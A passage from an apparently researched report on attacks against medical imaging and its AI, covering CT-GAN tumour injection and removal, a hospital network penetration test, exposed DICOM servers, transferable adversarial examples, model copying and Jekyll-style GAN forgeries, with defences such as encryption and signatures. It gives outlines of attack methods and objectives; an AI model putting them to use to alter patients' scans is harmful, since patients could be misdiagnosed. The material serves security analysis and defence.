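4. A generator fills the gap, using the surrounding tissue as a guide. It is a conditional GAN, which learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its output from real tissue.
5. The software restores the original scale, adds noise to match the grain of the scan, and blends the block back in.

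One generator learned only from nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it fills any gap with a nodule of about that size. The other learned from harmless specks under 3 millimetres and fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. Both learned from a free public collection of 888 lung scans, and each took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

The 32-voxel cube is about 0.02% of a full scan. A generator that works at this scale does not have to learn how a heart or a rib cage looks, which helps when there are few examples to learn from. The collection contained only 169 nodules of the right size, so the researchers added flipped, shifted and rotated copies. The rest of the scan remains the patient's own, so it still matches their body and their earlier scans, which a completely generated chest would have to imitate.

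Simply pasting in a real nodule from another patient works less well. Mirsky and colleagues did this automatically in ten healthy scans, mixed them with ten scans of real cancer and asked one of their radiologists to find the fakes. The radiologist caught all ten, but also called three genuine scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their grain did not match the surrounding tissue. Mirsky and colleagues contrast this with the near-perfect success of their generator, which came from radiologists who did not know about the attack. They did not test the pasted nodules on unsuspecting radiologists, who might also have missed them.

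### Three radiologists and a screening model

The main trial used 100 scans, 70 tampered and 30 authentic. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read them all. The researchers also ran a lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar public competition in 2017.

The radiologists first read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had injected cancer into 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30, and the other 20 were authentic. According to the paper's headline figures, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an injection and declared 94% of those with a removal healthy. The researchers then explained the attack and asked them to look for it in 20 more scans, five with injections, five with removals and ten authentic. The injections still deceived them 60% of the time and the removals 87%. The screening model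 reportedly misdiagnosed every tampered patient scan.

The detailed results are slightly less favourable to the attacker. When results are counted by patient, the unwarned radiologists missed 81 of 90 removals, or 90%. The model accepted all 30 injections but still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours the software had removed. Elsewhere the paper gives the success rates after the warning as 70% and 90%, which are the averages if the model is counted as a fourth reader that always fails. These discrepancies do not change the main result.

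The small number of readers matters more. Mirsky and colleagues argue that additional radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the readers' diagnoses agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This argument is reasonable for the first trial, in which almost every scan deceived almost everyone, but weak for the second, in which one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several injections. Each percentage after the warning also comes from only 15 readings, with three people looking at the same five patients, so 60% is nine readings and 87% is thirteen.

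The warning helped more with injections, which makes sense because a suspicious reader can examine an odd-looking nodule closely, whereas a removal leaves only ordinary-looking lung and the reader would have to examine all of it. Across the three radiologists, only 2 of 30 judgements about erased nodules were correct, while 5 of 23 judgements about untouched places wrongly reported an erasure. Warning hospital staff to watch for tampering would therefore do little for a patient whose tumour had been erased from the scan. It would probably help less than the trial suggests, because these readers had been told to expect fakes and half their scans were fake, whereas a hospital radiologist might never see one.

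Later tests may expose the attack. The radiologists thought that a third of the patients with injected nodules needed surgery or a biopsy immediately and that all of them needed follow-up. An unaltered follow-up scan would not show the false nodule, but doctors could easily assume that an infection had cleared up. An attacker who stays in the network could also alter the follow-up scan. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could make a false nodule appear to grow between scans, as a cancer would. An erased tumour would stay hidden until an unaltered scan or the patient's symptoms revealed it.

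### Why a more robust model would not help

A scan with an injected nodule is a forgery rather than an adversarial example, because a screening model that reports the nodule has read the altered image correctly.

Altering a scan violates data integrity because the file no longer matches what the scanner recorded. Making the model more robust does not address this. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when pixels change slightly, but the injected nodules averaged 14.4 millimetres across, and a model that ignored nodules of that size would miss real cancers. A more accurate model would, if anything, report the injected nodules more reliably. When an attacker removes a nodule, little evidence of it is left in the file for any model to find.

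AI is a poor safeguard against altered CT scans as a second reader. It usually agrees with the radiologist because both are reading the same altered file. A useful second opinion draws on other evidence, such as an earlier scan, a repeat scan or a biopsy.

Mirsky argues in *The Integrity of Medical AI* that conventional security protects against both forged scans and adversarial examples better than defences built into algorithms. This is true for alterations made after the scanner has recorded the image, but conventional security does not help when someone has corrupted the model or its training data.

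Software can also search scans for tampering, a separate task from diagnosis. In *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, Solaiyappan and Wen (2021) trained eight classifiers to distinguish CT-GAN's output from untouched images. The best reached 99% accuracy on small crops centred on the known location of each nodule or erasure, but in practice nobody would know where to crop for an erased nodule. On whole cross-sections, the neural networks scored between 43% and 61%, although three simpler methods reached 95% on a small test set. The study had only 106 tampered images, all from the same generator.

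### The test in a working hospital

With the hospital's full permission, Mirsky and colleagues carried out their penetration test, a break-in that looks for weaknesses, in its radiology department. They entered the CT room at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small device between the scanner and the hospital network. An alteration made there would reach both the radiologist and any AI.

The researchers then scanned a medical dummy. The hospital's system sent the scan across the network twice, and they could read both copies. One went to a web viewer without any encryption. The other went to the PACS over TLS, the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic, but they were surprised to find that its contents were not encrypted either. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members, which would be useful to an intruder even after the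 hospital had found and removed the device.

Other hospitals apparently left this traffic unencrypted too. The company that supplied the hospital's PACS had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, and it told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because encryption "is not common practice".

The test showed that a stranger could get into position to alter scans on the hospital's network, but it was not a complete attack. The altered scans that deceived the radiologists came from the public collection, and Mirsky and colleagues do not report that anyone made a diagnosis from a scan altered on the network. Because the test covered only one hospital, it also does not show how many others were equally vulnerable in 2019 or are now.

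### Imaging servers reachable from the internet

An attacker may not have to enter the building if the hospital's imaging server answers requests from the internet. Before CT-GAN, researchers counted 2,774 unprotected DICOM addresses in 2014 and 2,773 in 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem*. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers from a quick search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The methods differed too much for these figures to show a trend.

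In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Huq and Alves used Shodan in November and December 2025 to count 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries, about a third of them in the United States. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet themselves in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that appeared to run DICOM. They discarded 2,625, many of which looked like honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Of the remaining 4,021, all but 42 accepted an unencrypted connection without authenticating the client.

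The two recent totals are close, but such counts depend on the method. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) found more than 30 exposed systems in the UK by checking only the port (a numbered network channel) that DICOM traffic normally uses. Huq and Alves checked several ports and counted 75.

Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, but ownership is hard to establish from an address, so it is unclear how many of these servers belong to hospitals. About half of the services had disappeared by April. An earlier study cited by Yaben and colleagues found over 16 million personal records on 3,806 exposed servers, so not all such servers are harmless test machines.

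For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues did not try to read or store any scans on the servers they found. They installed six DICOM products in their laboratory, and in the basic set-up any program that could connect could use every DICOM command, including the one that stores a new image. A stranger could plant a false scan on a server configured this way. Changing a diagnosis is harder, because the hospital must be using the server for current reporting and the attacker has to replace the right patient's scan before the radiologist opens it. An exposed server that holds only old scans is a serious privacy problem but is of little use for this attack.

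There is little evidence that anyone is trying to alter CT scans inside hospital networks. Yaben and colleagues ran two honeypots for 324 days and recorded 15 searches for whole lists of patients, 12 of them from one academic institution. Nobody used the command that downloads images directly. Serious attackers may have recognised the honeypots and left, since the honeypot software is easy to identify. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically.

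None of these internet scans covers the network inside a hospital, where Mirsky and colleagues placed their device. An intruder who gets in through a phishing email or a stolen password can reach a PACS that no internet scan would find.

### Encrypted transport and digital signatures

The DICOM standard has included encrypted connections since about 2000 and digital signatures since 2001, but both are optional. The standards body, also called DICOM, says its role is to facilitate encryption, not mandate it. The TLS rules in the 2026 edition match current internet practice, but a hospital can still run its scanners without following them.

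Few of the exposed servers appear to use encryption. Huq and Alves found only five of 3,627 (0.14%) on the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, although they note that some servers may use TLS on other ports. Servers left open to the internet are probably worse protected than average, so this figure is weak evidence of how common encryption is in hospitals generally.

Evidence from inside hospitals is thinner and older. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, wrote that hospitals did not commonly use encryption or digital signatures in their internal networks, and that very few scanners supported them. Hospitals had little reason to request these features while their other equipment lacked them, so manufacturers had little reason to add them. Both measures also depend on certificates, which are digital identity documents that must be replaced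 regularly, and there was no accepted way to manage these across equipment from many manufacturers. *Do You Need DICOM TLS?* (2024), an article from the medical software consultancy Innolitics, suggests limited progress, with encrypted DICOM common only at the PACS end. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues knew of PACS suppliers that offered digital signatures but had never seen them in use.

Encrypted transport and signatures protect against different attackers. Encrypted transport protects a scan while it is being sent, and a signature lets the recipient check whether anyone has changed the scan since the scanner signed it. The table is based on how each measure works and assumes that the hospital has set both up correctly.

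| Where the attacker alters the scan | Encrypted transport | Signature made by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| On the scanner's workstation, before signing | Does not help | Does not help |
| On the network between scanner and PACS | Prevents it | Reveals it |
| In the PACS archive | Does not help | Reveals it |
| In the radiologist's viewing software | Does not help | Unreliable, because the same software checks the signature |

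Encryption would have stopped the device in the penetration test, provided that it actually encrypted the contents and each machine checked the other's certificate. Encryption is also easier to add to old equipment. Eichelberg and colleagues describe gateways that accept an ordinary DICOM connection and pass the scan on in encrypted form. The link between scanner and gateway stays unprotected, so the gateway should be as close to the scanner as possible.

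Signatures protect against more of these attacks, but only if someone checks them. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who alters a signed scan can delete the signature. In a hospital where most scans are unsigned, the result looks normal. The viewing software would need a list of the scanners that sign their images, and would have to raise an alarm when a scan from one of them arrives without a valid signature.

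The AI server also needs to check the scan's signature. If the hospital removes the patient's name from the header before sending the scan out, a signature that covers the whole file becomes invalid. DICOM allows a signature to cover only part of a file, so the scanner could sign the pixels separately. The AI server could then verify the image without knowing the patient's identity, while the hospital keeps a second signature that ties the image to the patient.

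## Attacks prepared without access to the hospital's model

The attacker in the CT-GAN study needed no knowledge of the hospital's AI, because a forged tumour deceives both software and radiologists. An attacker who wants to deceive only the software needs an adversarial example, a scan that causes the software to err but looks ordinary to a radiologist. Suppliers of clinical AI generally keep their models secret, so the attacker has to prepare the adversarial example on a surrogate model, trained either on public scans or on the outputs of the hospital's model.

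### Training a surrogate on public scans

An attacker who uses public scans needs no contact with the hospital's model until the altered scan arrives:

1. The attacker downloads a public collection of labelled scans of the right modality. ChestX-ray14, for example, contains 112,120 chest radiographs labelled for 14 findings.
2. They train a surrogate to do roughly what the hospital's software does. Most people would start from a standard network that already recognises everyday photographs, because this pretraining saves time and often improves accuracy.
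3. They take the scan that the hospital's software should misread and run an attack such as projected gradient descent on the surrogate, keeping the change small enough to escape notice.
4. They place the altered scan where the hospital's software will read it, and hope that it transfers.

The attacker may not need medical images for training. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which Minagi and colleagues computed effective changes to medical images after training only on non-medical ones.

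The four-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1, 1, −2) shows why an image can transfer and why it can fail to. With a change of 0.02 per pixel, an attacker who knew the weights could lower the example image's score from 0.10 to −0.02 and turn "abnormal" into "normal". Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, whose second weight has the wrong sign. They will darken the second pixel when they should brighten it, so the score falls by only 0.08 and the image stays "abnormal". In general, for a linear target with weights w,

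fall in score = ε × (sum of |w| where the signs agree − sum of |w| where they differ).

The surrogate's weights can therefore differ from the target's, as long as the direction is the same in both models for most of the pixels that matter. If fewer directions match, the attacker can compensate with a larger change to each pixel (just over 0.025 here, instead of just under 0.017), but a larger change is easier to see.

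In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) use decision boundaries to explain why an attack prepared on one deep network can also work on another. A classifier's decision boundary separates the images it calls diseased from those it calls healthy. Bortsova and colleagues cite experiments by Tramèr and colleagues in which the boundaries of two models were closer to each other, on average, than to the images. A change that moves an image across one boundary will therefore probably move it across the other.

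### Experiments on eyes, chests and lymph nodes

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on what the attacker gets right about the target. Their attacker can alter the image but cannot query the model, and will accept any wrong answer. They used three public collections:

- 88,702 photographs of the retina, in which the models looked for diabetic retinopathy that needs a specialist
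- the 112,120 chest radiographs of ChestX-ray14
- 327,680 microscope images of lymph node tissue, in which the models looked for spreading breast cancer

Every model used one of two standard architectures, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121. The researchers set aside test images and split the rest in half, with no patient in both halves. They could then train the surrogate on the target's training images or on images from other patients.

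The researchers tried six sizes of change and chose 1% of the full brightness range, or about 2.5 steps on a 256-level grey scale. A change of this size was almost invisible in the eye and tissue images, but they could see it faintly on chest radiographs when they compared the original and altered versions. They judged visibility themselves and did not test it on clinicians. As a control, they shuffled each computed change at random across the image, which preserved its size but destroyed its pattern. The shuffled version lowered the AUROC by 0.01 at most, so the pattern caused the damage.

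Larger changes usually transferred better, but they became visible before they were highly effective. Bortsova and colleagues contrast this with Ma and colleagues, who called medical systems easier to attack than systems for everyday photographs. Ma and colleagues tested white-box attacks, which succeed with much smaller changes.

#### Shared pretraining

The first set of experiments compared models pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, with models trained from random weights. The target and the surrogate learned from the same scans. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over two attack methods and both architectures, where a lower value means a more successful attack.

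| Target and surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest radiographs | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained: no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained: same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained: different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Neither pretrained: no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained: same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither pretrained: different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

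On eye photographs and chest radiographs, the attack was much stronger when the surrogate and the target model were both pretrained on ImageNet. A pretrained surrogate reduced a pretrained chest model to chance performance even when their architectures differed. On tissue images, shared pretraining weakened the attack. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that attacks transferred better where pretraining improved accuracy more. The improvement was largest on eye photographs, smaller on chest radiographs and absent on tissue images. They suggest that models that gain more from pretraining also keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, and so resemble other pretrained models more closely.

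An attacker who guesses wrongly about whether the target model was pretrained does much worse. When the eye model was pretrained and a surrogate of the same architecture was not, the attack lowered the eye model's AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.80. But pretraining is so common that attackers can easily guess it, and several chest X-ray products may start from the same pretrained weights.

#### Different patients and a different architecture

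In the second set of experiments, neither model was pretrained, and the researchers varied the surrogate's training images.

| Surrogate | Eye photographs | Chest radiographs | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, other patients, half as many images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
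| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, other patients, half as many images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

According to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier black-box study of medical models that they knew of had trained the surrogate on the target's own data. Finlayson and colleagues also gave both models the same architecture and pretraining. This setup is the easiest to run, since a research group often has one dataset and one preferred network, but it favours the attacker. Networks with the same design and training images tend to learn the same cues, including accidental ones such as a hospital's text marker in the corner of an image, and an attack on a shared cue works on both.

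The table shows the size of this advantage. On chest radiographs, the attack lowered the AUROC by 0.27 when the surrogate had the target's architecture and images, but by only 0.06 when it had a different architecture and half as many images, from other patients. On eye photographs, the drop was 0.42 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. A real attacker might do worse, because both halves of each collection came from the same source, while a supplier's private scans may come from other scanners and populations.

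These figures would be more reassuring if suppliers avoided pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues tested pretrained targets and surrogates trained on different patients' images only where the target's dataset was small, a tenth the size of the surrogate's. The attack reduced the eye model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13 when the architectures matched and to 0.45 when they differed. The chest model's AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.58 and 0.62, respectively. For eye photographs, an attacker whose surrogate differs from the target in both training data and architecture can therefore still do serious damage if both models were pretrained. The effect on chest radiographs was smaller, though the chest model was already weak before the attack.

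AUROC also does not measure the chance that one particular altered film will cross a product's threshold, which an attacker would want to know. The researchers altered every test image and measured how well the model still ranked them. Their test counted any wrong answer, but someone who wants autonomous software to clear a film has to suppress every finding at once.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

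*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) is a much larger comparison and reports higher success rates, but its method makes them hard to interpret. It combined four medical image collections, seven models, seven attacks and five sizes of change into 3,500 tests. Four of the models were convolutional networks, the older design, which analyses an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Three were vision transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly. Images altered to fool one convolutional network also fooled another, unseen one 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair. Between transformers, the rate was 91% to 93%. On chest radiographs, the rates were 53% between convolutional networks and 100% between transformers.

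Curl and colleagues write that they used the models with their ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning". If so, the models had never learned to read medical images and would have misclassified most of them even without an attack. These errors would inflate the success rate, because the study counts an attack as successful whenever the model misclassifies the altered image. One result supports this suspicion. Making the change to the image 16 times larger raised the success rate of attacks transferred between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Bortsova and colleagues, who trained their models on the medical task, found that larger changes made attacks much more effective. With projected gradient descent on chest radiographs, the AUROC fell from 0.65 at the smallest change to 0.45 at the largest.

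In the same study, Curl and colleagues found that an attack computed on several models together succeeded 92% of the time against unseen models, compared with about 81% for single-model attacks. Combining surrogates makes sense for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture. However, they describe combining all the surrogates in a family, and each model in a family also served as a target, so the attack may have used the target's own gradient. They also didn't test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction, which an attacker who guessed the wrong architecture would need.

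Their recommendation still holds despite these problems. They argue that researchers should report how visible an alteration is as well as how often it works, because a success rate alone does not distinguish a faint change from a glaring one.

An attacker can also choose a better kind of surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested how adversarial training affects a model's usefulness as a surrogate, using eight small models to attack 16 larger ones on 2,000 everyday photographs. The table shows how often the targets still classified the altered photographs correctly.

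| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training protected the targets against attacks prepared on ordinary surrogates, but this advantage disappeared when the surrogate was also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues propose an explanation based on maps of which pixels influenced each answer. In their example, an ordinary model relied on the texture of an ostrich's feathers, while an adversarially trained one relied on its head, body and legs. Different models are more likely to rely on the bird's shape than on a particular texture, so an attack that targets the shape works on more of them.

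It is unclear whether the same would happen with scans. Many diseases appear as faint texture with no distinct outline, so there may be less shared shape to attack. The permitted change was also about six times larger than the one Bortsova and colleagues used, which was already faintly visible on chest radiographs. Still, a hospital supplier should not assume that adversarial training protects against transferred images, because an attacker can train a surrogate the same way.

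Other researchers try to improve transfer by choosing where to alter the image. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confines the changes to the diseased area and aims them at the features that most influence the surrogate's answer. It reports better transfer than earlier methods on skin and retinal images. The attack could be less effective in a clinic, because doctors look hardest at the diseased area and changes there are the most likely to alter the correct reading.

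### Copying the model from its answers

An attacker who can query the hospital's model can train the surrogate on its answers, without having to guess how the hospital's model was built. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, tested this with a method they call QueryWise. They limited themselves to 5,000 queries, whereas some attacks on models for everyday photographs use millions. The target model returned only its top answer, without a confidence score.

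Their main target was a published model that looks for gallbladder cancer on ultrasound. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker sends 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos to the target and trains a first copy on its answers.
2. The first copy labels the remaining 10,800 or so frames, which costs no queries. A second copy learns from the target's answers and from the new labels that the first copy was confident about. A slowly updated average of the second copy also helps with the labelling, so that one bad batch of images does not throw the training off course.

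The original model was right on 90.2% of the test images. The most accurate copy reached 77.0%, compared with 71.3% for the same network without the second stage. Raj and colleagues point out that the copy's accuracy exceeds the 70.0% and 68.3% that two radiologists scored in an earlier study. The percentages correspond to a test set of 122 images, though, so the second stage added only seven correct answers. The copying may also have been easier than usual because largely the same researchers had published both the target's training images and the videos.

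For an attacker, the copy's agreement with the original matters more than its accuracy, because the copy should also make the original's mistakes. The highest agreement was 80.3%, from a copy that was right only 73.0% of the time. Raj and colleagues did not test whether images altered to fool the copy would also fool the original. They might not, because two models can agree on most ordinary scans and still respond differently to a small computed change.

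The method worked less well on the second target, which classified lung ultrasound as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. The copy was 63.9% accurate, compared with 89.9% for the original and 66.0% for a simpler method. The copy recognised only a third of the COVID-19 images, while the original recognised 83%.

Suppliers can try to make copies of a model less accurate by distorting its output. Raj and colleagues tested three such defences on the gallbladder model, and none worked consistently. One cut the original's accuracy from 89.3% to 80.3%, while one copy's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.7%. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy for an unreliable defence.

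#### Who could collect 5,000 answers

Whether 5,000 queries would stand out depends on how many scans the service normally handles. The liver-fat service that Chatterjee and colleagues built analysed 991 scans in 60 days and would take ten months to reach 5,000. The Kaunas clinic that uses ChestLink performs about 110,000 chest examinations a year and would reach 5,000 in 17 days. A radiographer sending public scans through the normal route would have to register thousands of invented patients, which colleagues would probably notice. The contractor who maintains the link to the AI server could pass the scans off as test traffic.

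Raj and colleagues assume the attacker is a competitor who pays for access and wants a cheap model of their own. A researcher who evaluates a product for a hospital has better access. For a legitimate study, Storey and colleagues ran 63,083 films through Annalise CXR, more than twelve times the QueryWise query budget.

An insider might be able to copy the model without sending it any queries. In hospitals that store the AI's results in the PACS, as the LungIMPACT hospitals did, the archive already contains thousands of scans with the software's results, and anyone who can export both could train a copy on them. These scans should also work better than a public collection because they come from the hospital's own machines and patients. Limiting queries would not prevent this kind of copying.

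An insider who can delete the software's flags does not need a copy of the model. A copy is most useful to someone who can read many results but change only one scan, such as a former evaluator of the product who later wants to manipulate their own image or works with an accomplice.

### Detectors of altered pixels

Hospitals could also screen incoming scans for adversarial changes before the diagnostic model reads them. Joel and colleagues trained five such detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one grey level, cut the diagnostic model's accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.7% on MRI. The best detector distinguished altered images from clean ones with 100% accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90% on MRI. The weakest was 67% accurate on mammograms.

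The detectors did worse on smaller changes, which Joel and colleagues consider tolerable because such changes are also less likely to fool the diagnostic model. However, the test conditions favoured the detectors, because each had learned from attacks on the same diagnostic model it was protecting, and its test contained a clean version of every altered image. In a hospital, nearly every scan is genuine, so false alarms would add up. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean film in 1,000 would have raised about 93 false alarms over the LungIMPACT trial.

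These attackers also tried to fool only the diagnostic model, not the detector. In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the attacker knows about the defence. They rebuilt five published defences and designed a new attack on each. The table gives accuracy on classification tasks.

| Defence | Scans | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack designed for the defence |
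|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual activity inside the model | Chest radiographs | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Average of several models | CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise removal | Chest radiographs | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Extra layers meant to resist small changes | Chest radiographs | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| Detector combined with adversarial training | Chest radiographs | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
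| Detector combined with adversarial training | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The detector of unusual activity records the output of the model's last hidden layer, h(x), for many clean images and works out what is typical. It then rejects any image whose h(x) would be improbable. Levy and colleagues defeated it by giving the attack two goals at once. In outline, it searches for a small change that minimises

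(error relative to the answer the attacker wants) + c × ‖h(x′) − μ‖²,

where μ is the average of h over clean images and c sets the balance between the goals. The result is a scan that the model misreads while its internal activity looks ordinary. The detector's actual formula, which also takes account of how the activity normally varies, made the search unstable, but this rough substitute was good enough to fool the real detector. Joel and colleagues cited the same detector a year later as evidence that detection is feasible.

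Most of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the model and its defence, which an outsider rarely has. The exception was the attack on built-in noise removal, where Levy and colleagues computed the changes on surrogate models with the same defensive design as the target. Under their definition of limited knowledge, the attacker may also know the target's training data. The 3% therefore comes from the conditions that Bortsova and colleagues found most favourable to transfer. A detector would probably do better than in the last column against an attacker who has to guess the model, its training data and the detector, but how much better is unknown.

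Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should protect the network and verify digital signatures instead of relying on detectors. An insurer that suspects the clinic signing the images might still find a detector useful, particularly if it keeps the detector's design secret.

### Transfer to commercial products

The targets in all these experiments were models that researchers had trained or published themselves. Bortsova and colleagues reduced their chest radiographs to 256 by 256 pixels and assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network. A hospital radiograph usually has several million pixels, and a commercial product may crop it, adjust its contrast and shrink it in ways that the supplier does not disclose. A change computed for the small image would have to still work after the attacker enlarged it to fit the original radiograph and the product shrank it again. This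 resizing would probably average out some of the fine pattern.

Attackers who don't know how the hospital processes its images can compute a change that works under many kinds of processing, but such a change may need to be larger and so easier to see. They also don't know whether the product combines several networks, where its thresholds lie, or whether a recent update replaced the model. They cannot check any of this without querying the product, and a failed attempt might look like an ordinary scan that the software read correctly.

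Bortsova and colleagues want suppliers to keep attackers partly uncertain about the model by not disclosing its architecture, its pretraining or the names of any public datasets used. Suppliers would still publish how the product was evaluated, so that buyers can judge whether it works. Levy and colleagues object that obscurity does not provide security. Secrecy would not stop an employee of the supplier or someone who can copy the model from its outputs, but the experiments on data and architecture suggest that it would make attacks by anyone else considerably less likely to work.

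Avoiding pretraining as a precaution would reduce accuracy more. Without it, the eye model's AUROC on clean images fell from 0.94 to 0.86, and from 0.88 to 0.61 when there were few training images. Attacks prepared with other patients' data hardly affected the model that scored 0.61, but it was barely better than chance even on clean images. Bortsova and colleagues recommend giving up standard components only where this does not reduce accuracy much. They also suggest that the supplier or another organisation test a closed product privately against the most likely attacks. For a chest X-ray product, such a test would have to use full-size DICOM files and pass them through the same processing as a hospital's scans.

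## Generators trained on public scans that insert or remove disease

An attacker who cannot find out which model a hospital uses can instead forge what the scan shows, because a convincing forgery deceives any reader, human or software. Making the forgery requires a generator trained on many scans, which public research collections provide.

*Jekyll*, by Neal Mangaokar and colleagues, describes an attack that redraws the whole medical image, whereas CT-GAN fills in one small block of a CT scan. Jekyll can therefore add disease that has no single location, such as the scattered damage that diabetes does to the retina.

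### What the attacker has and lacks

The study makes four assumptions:

1. The attacker can reach the victim's image in the archive or on the network, replace it with an altered version, and remove the original before anyone sees it.
2. They can download public scans labelled with each patient's condition and an anonymous patient number. Nobody needs to have outlined the disease on the images.
3. They have one image of the victim, the new one, and no earlier ones.
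4. They don't know how the hospital will read the image, and they cannot query its diagnostic model.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, and Mangaokar and colleagues did not test it. They instead cite weak security in PACS installations and the break-in by Mirsky and colleagues. They ran their experiments on their own computers, using public images.

### How the generator learns

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images and the discriminator scores how real they look. Training repeats three steps:

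1. The generator makes a batch of images.
2. The discriminator scores them along with a batch of real scans, and the training program adjusts it to separate the two better.
3. The program adjusts the generator so that its next images will look more real to the discriminator, whose gradient shows which way each pixel should change.

In theory, training ends when the discriminator can only guess which images are real, but in practice it stops earlier, and the generated images may keep faint faults such as a grid pattern.

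Jekyll starts from the victim's scan, whereas a basic GAN starts from random numbers and so doesn't let the attacker choose whose chest it generates. Jekyll builds on CycleGAN, which learns to turn one kind of image into another from two unmatched collections. Matched pairs would be easier to learn from, but public collections rarely include scans of the same patient with and without the disease.

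Jekyll trains two generators together. Write x for a healthy image and y for a diseased one. G adds the disease, F removes it, and each has its own discriminator. The generators try to minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

L = λ₁·L_adv + λ₂·L_disease + λ₃·L_cycle + λ₄·L_identity

- L_adv measures realism. For G it is the average of D(y)² plus the average of (D(G(x)) − 1)², where D is the discriminator for diseased images. G lowers this by bringing the scores of its images close to 1. D raises it by pushing those scores away from 1 and the scores of real images away from 0. A matching term covers F.
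- L_disease is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of disease that a separately trained classifier assigns to G(x). The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.
- L_cycle is the average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ plus the average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. If G adds a disease and F takes it away again, the result should match the original. A generator that moved the patient's ribs would make this difficult.
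- L_identity is the average of ‖E(x) − E(G(x))‖₁ + ‖E(F(G(x))) − E(G(x))‖₁. E stands for the internal features of a network that has learned to tell patients apart.

The identity term compares features, not names, so the network behind E can learn from other people's scans. One image of the victim is therefore enough.

### Results on chests and retinas

For chest radiographs, the researchers trained the generator on ChestX-ray14 scans from 24,000 patients and kept another 6,805 patients for testing. They added either cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They added diabetic retinopathy to retinal photographs from the screening platform EyePACS. Training one generator took about 17 hours on a single graphics card. The cardiomegaly generator apparently learned from only 1,349 diseased images and 35,352 healthy ones (the paper's table seems to have these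 two headings reversed).

The researchers then ran two new classifiers on the altered images, one to detect the disease and the other to identify the patient. Both were trained on patients who were not in the generator's training data. In the table, the first figure is the share of images classified as diseased, and the second is the share matched to the right patient. The lower rows show results when the researchers left out parts of the objective or used Pix2Pix, an older method designed for matched pairs, on random pairs.

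| Generator | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Proliferative retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jekyll | 82.8% / 95.2% | 95.7% / 94.4% | 100% / 88.4% |
| No disease term | 49.4% / 94.6% | 55.2% / 97.1% | 89.3% / 93.8% |
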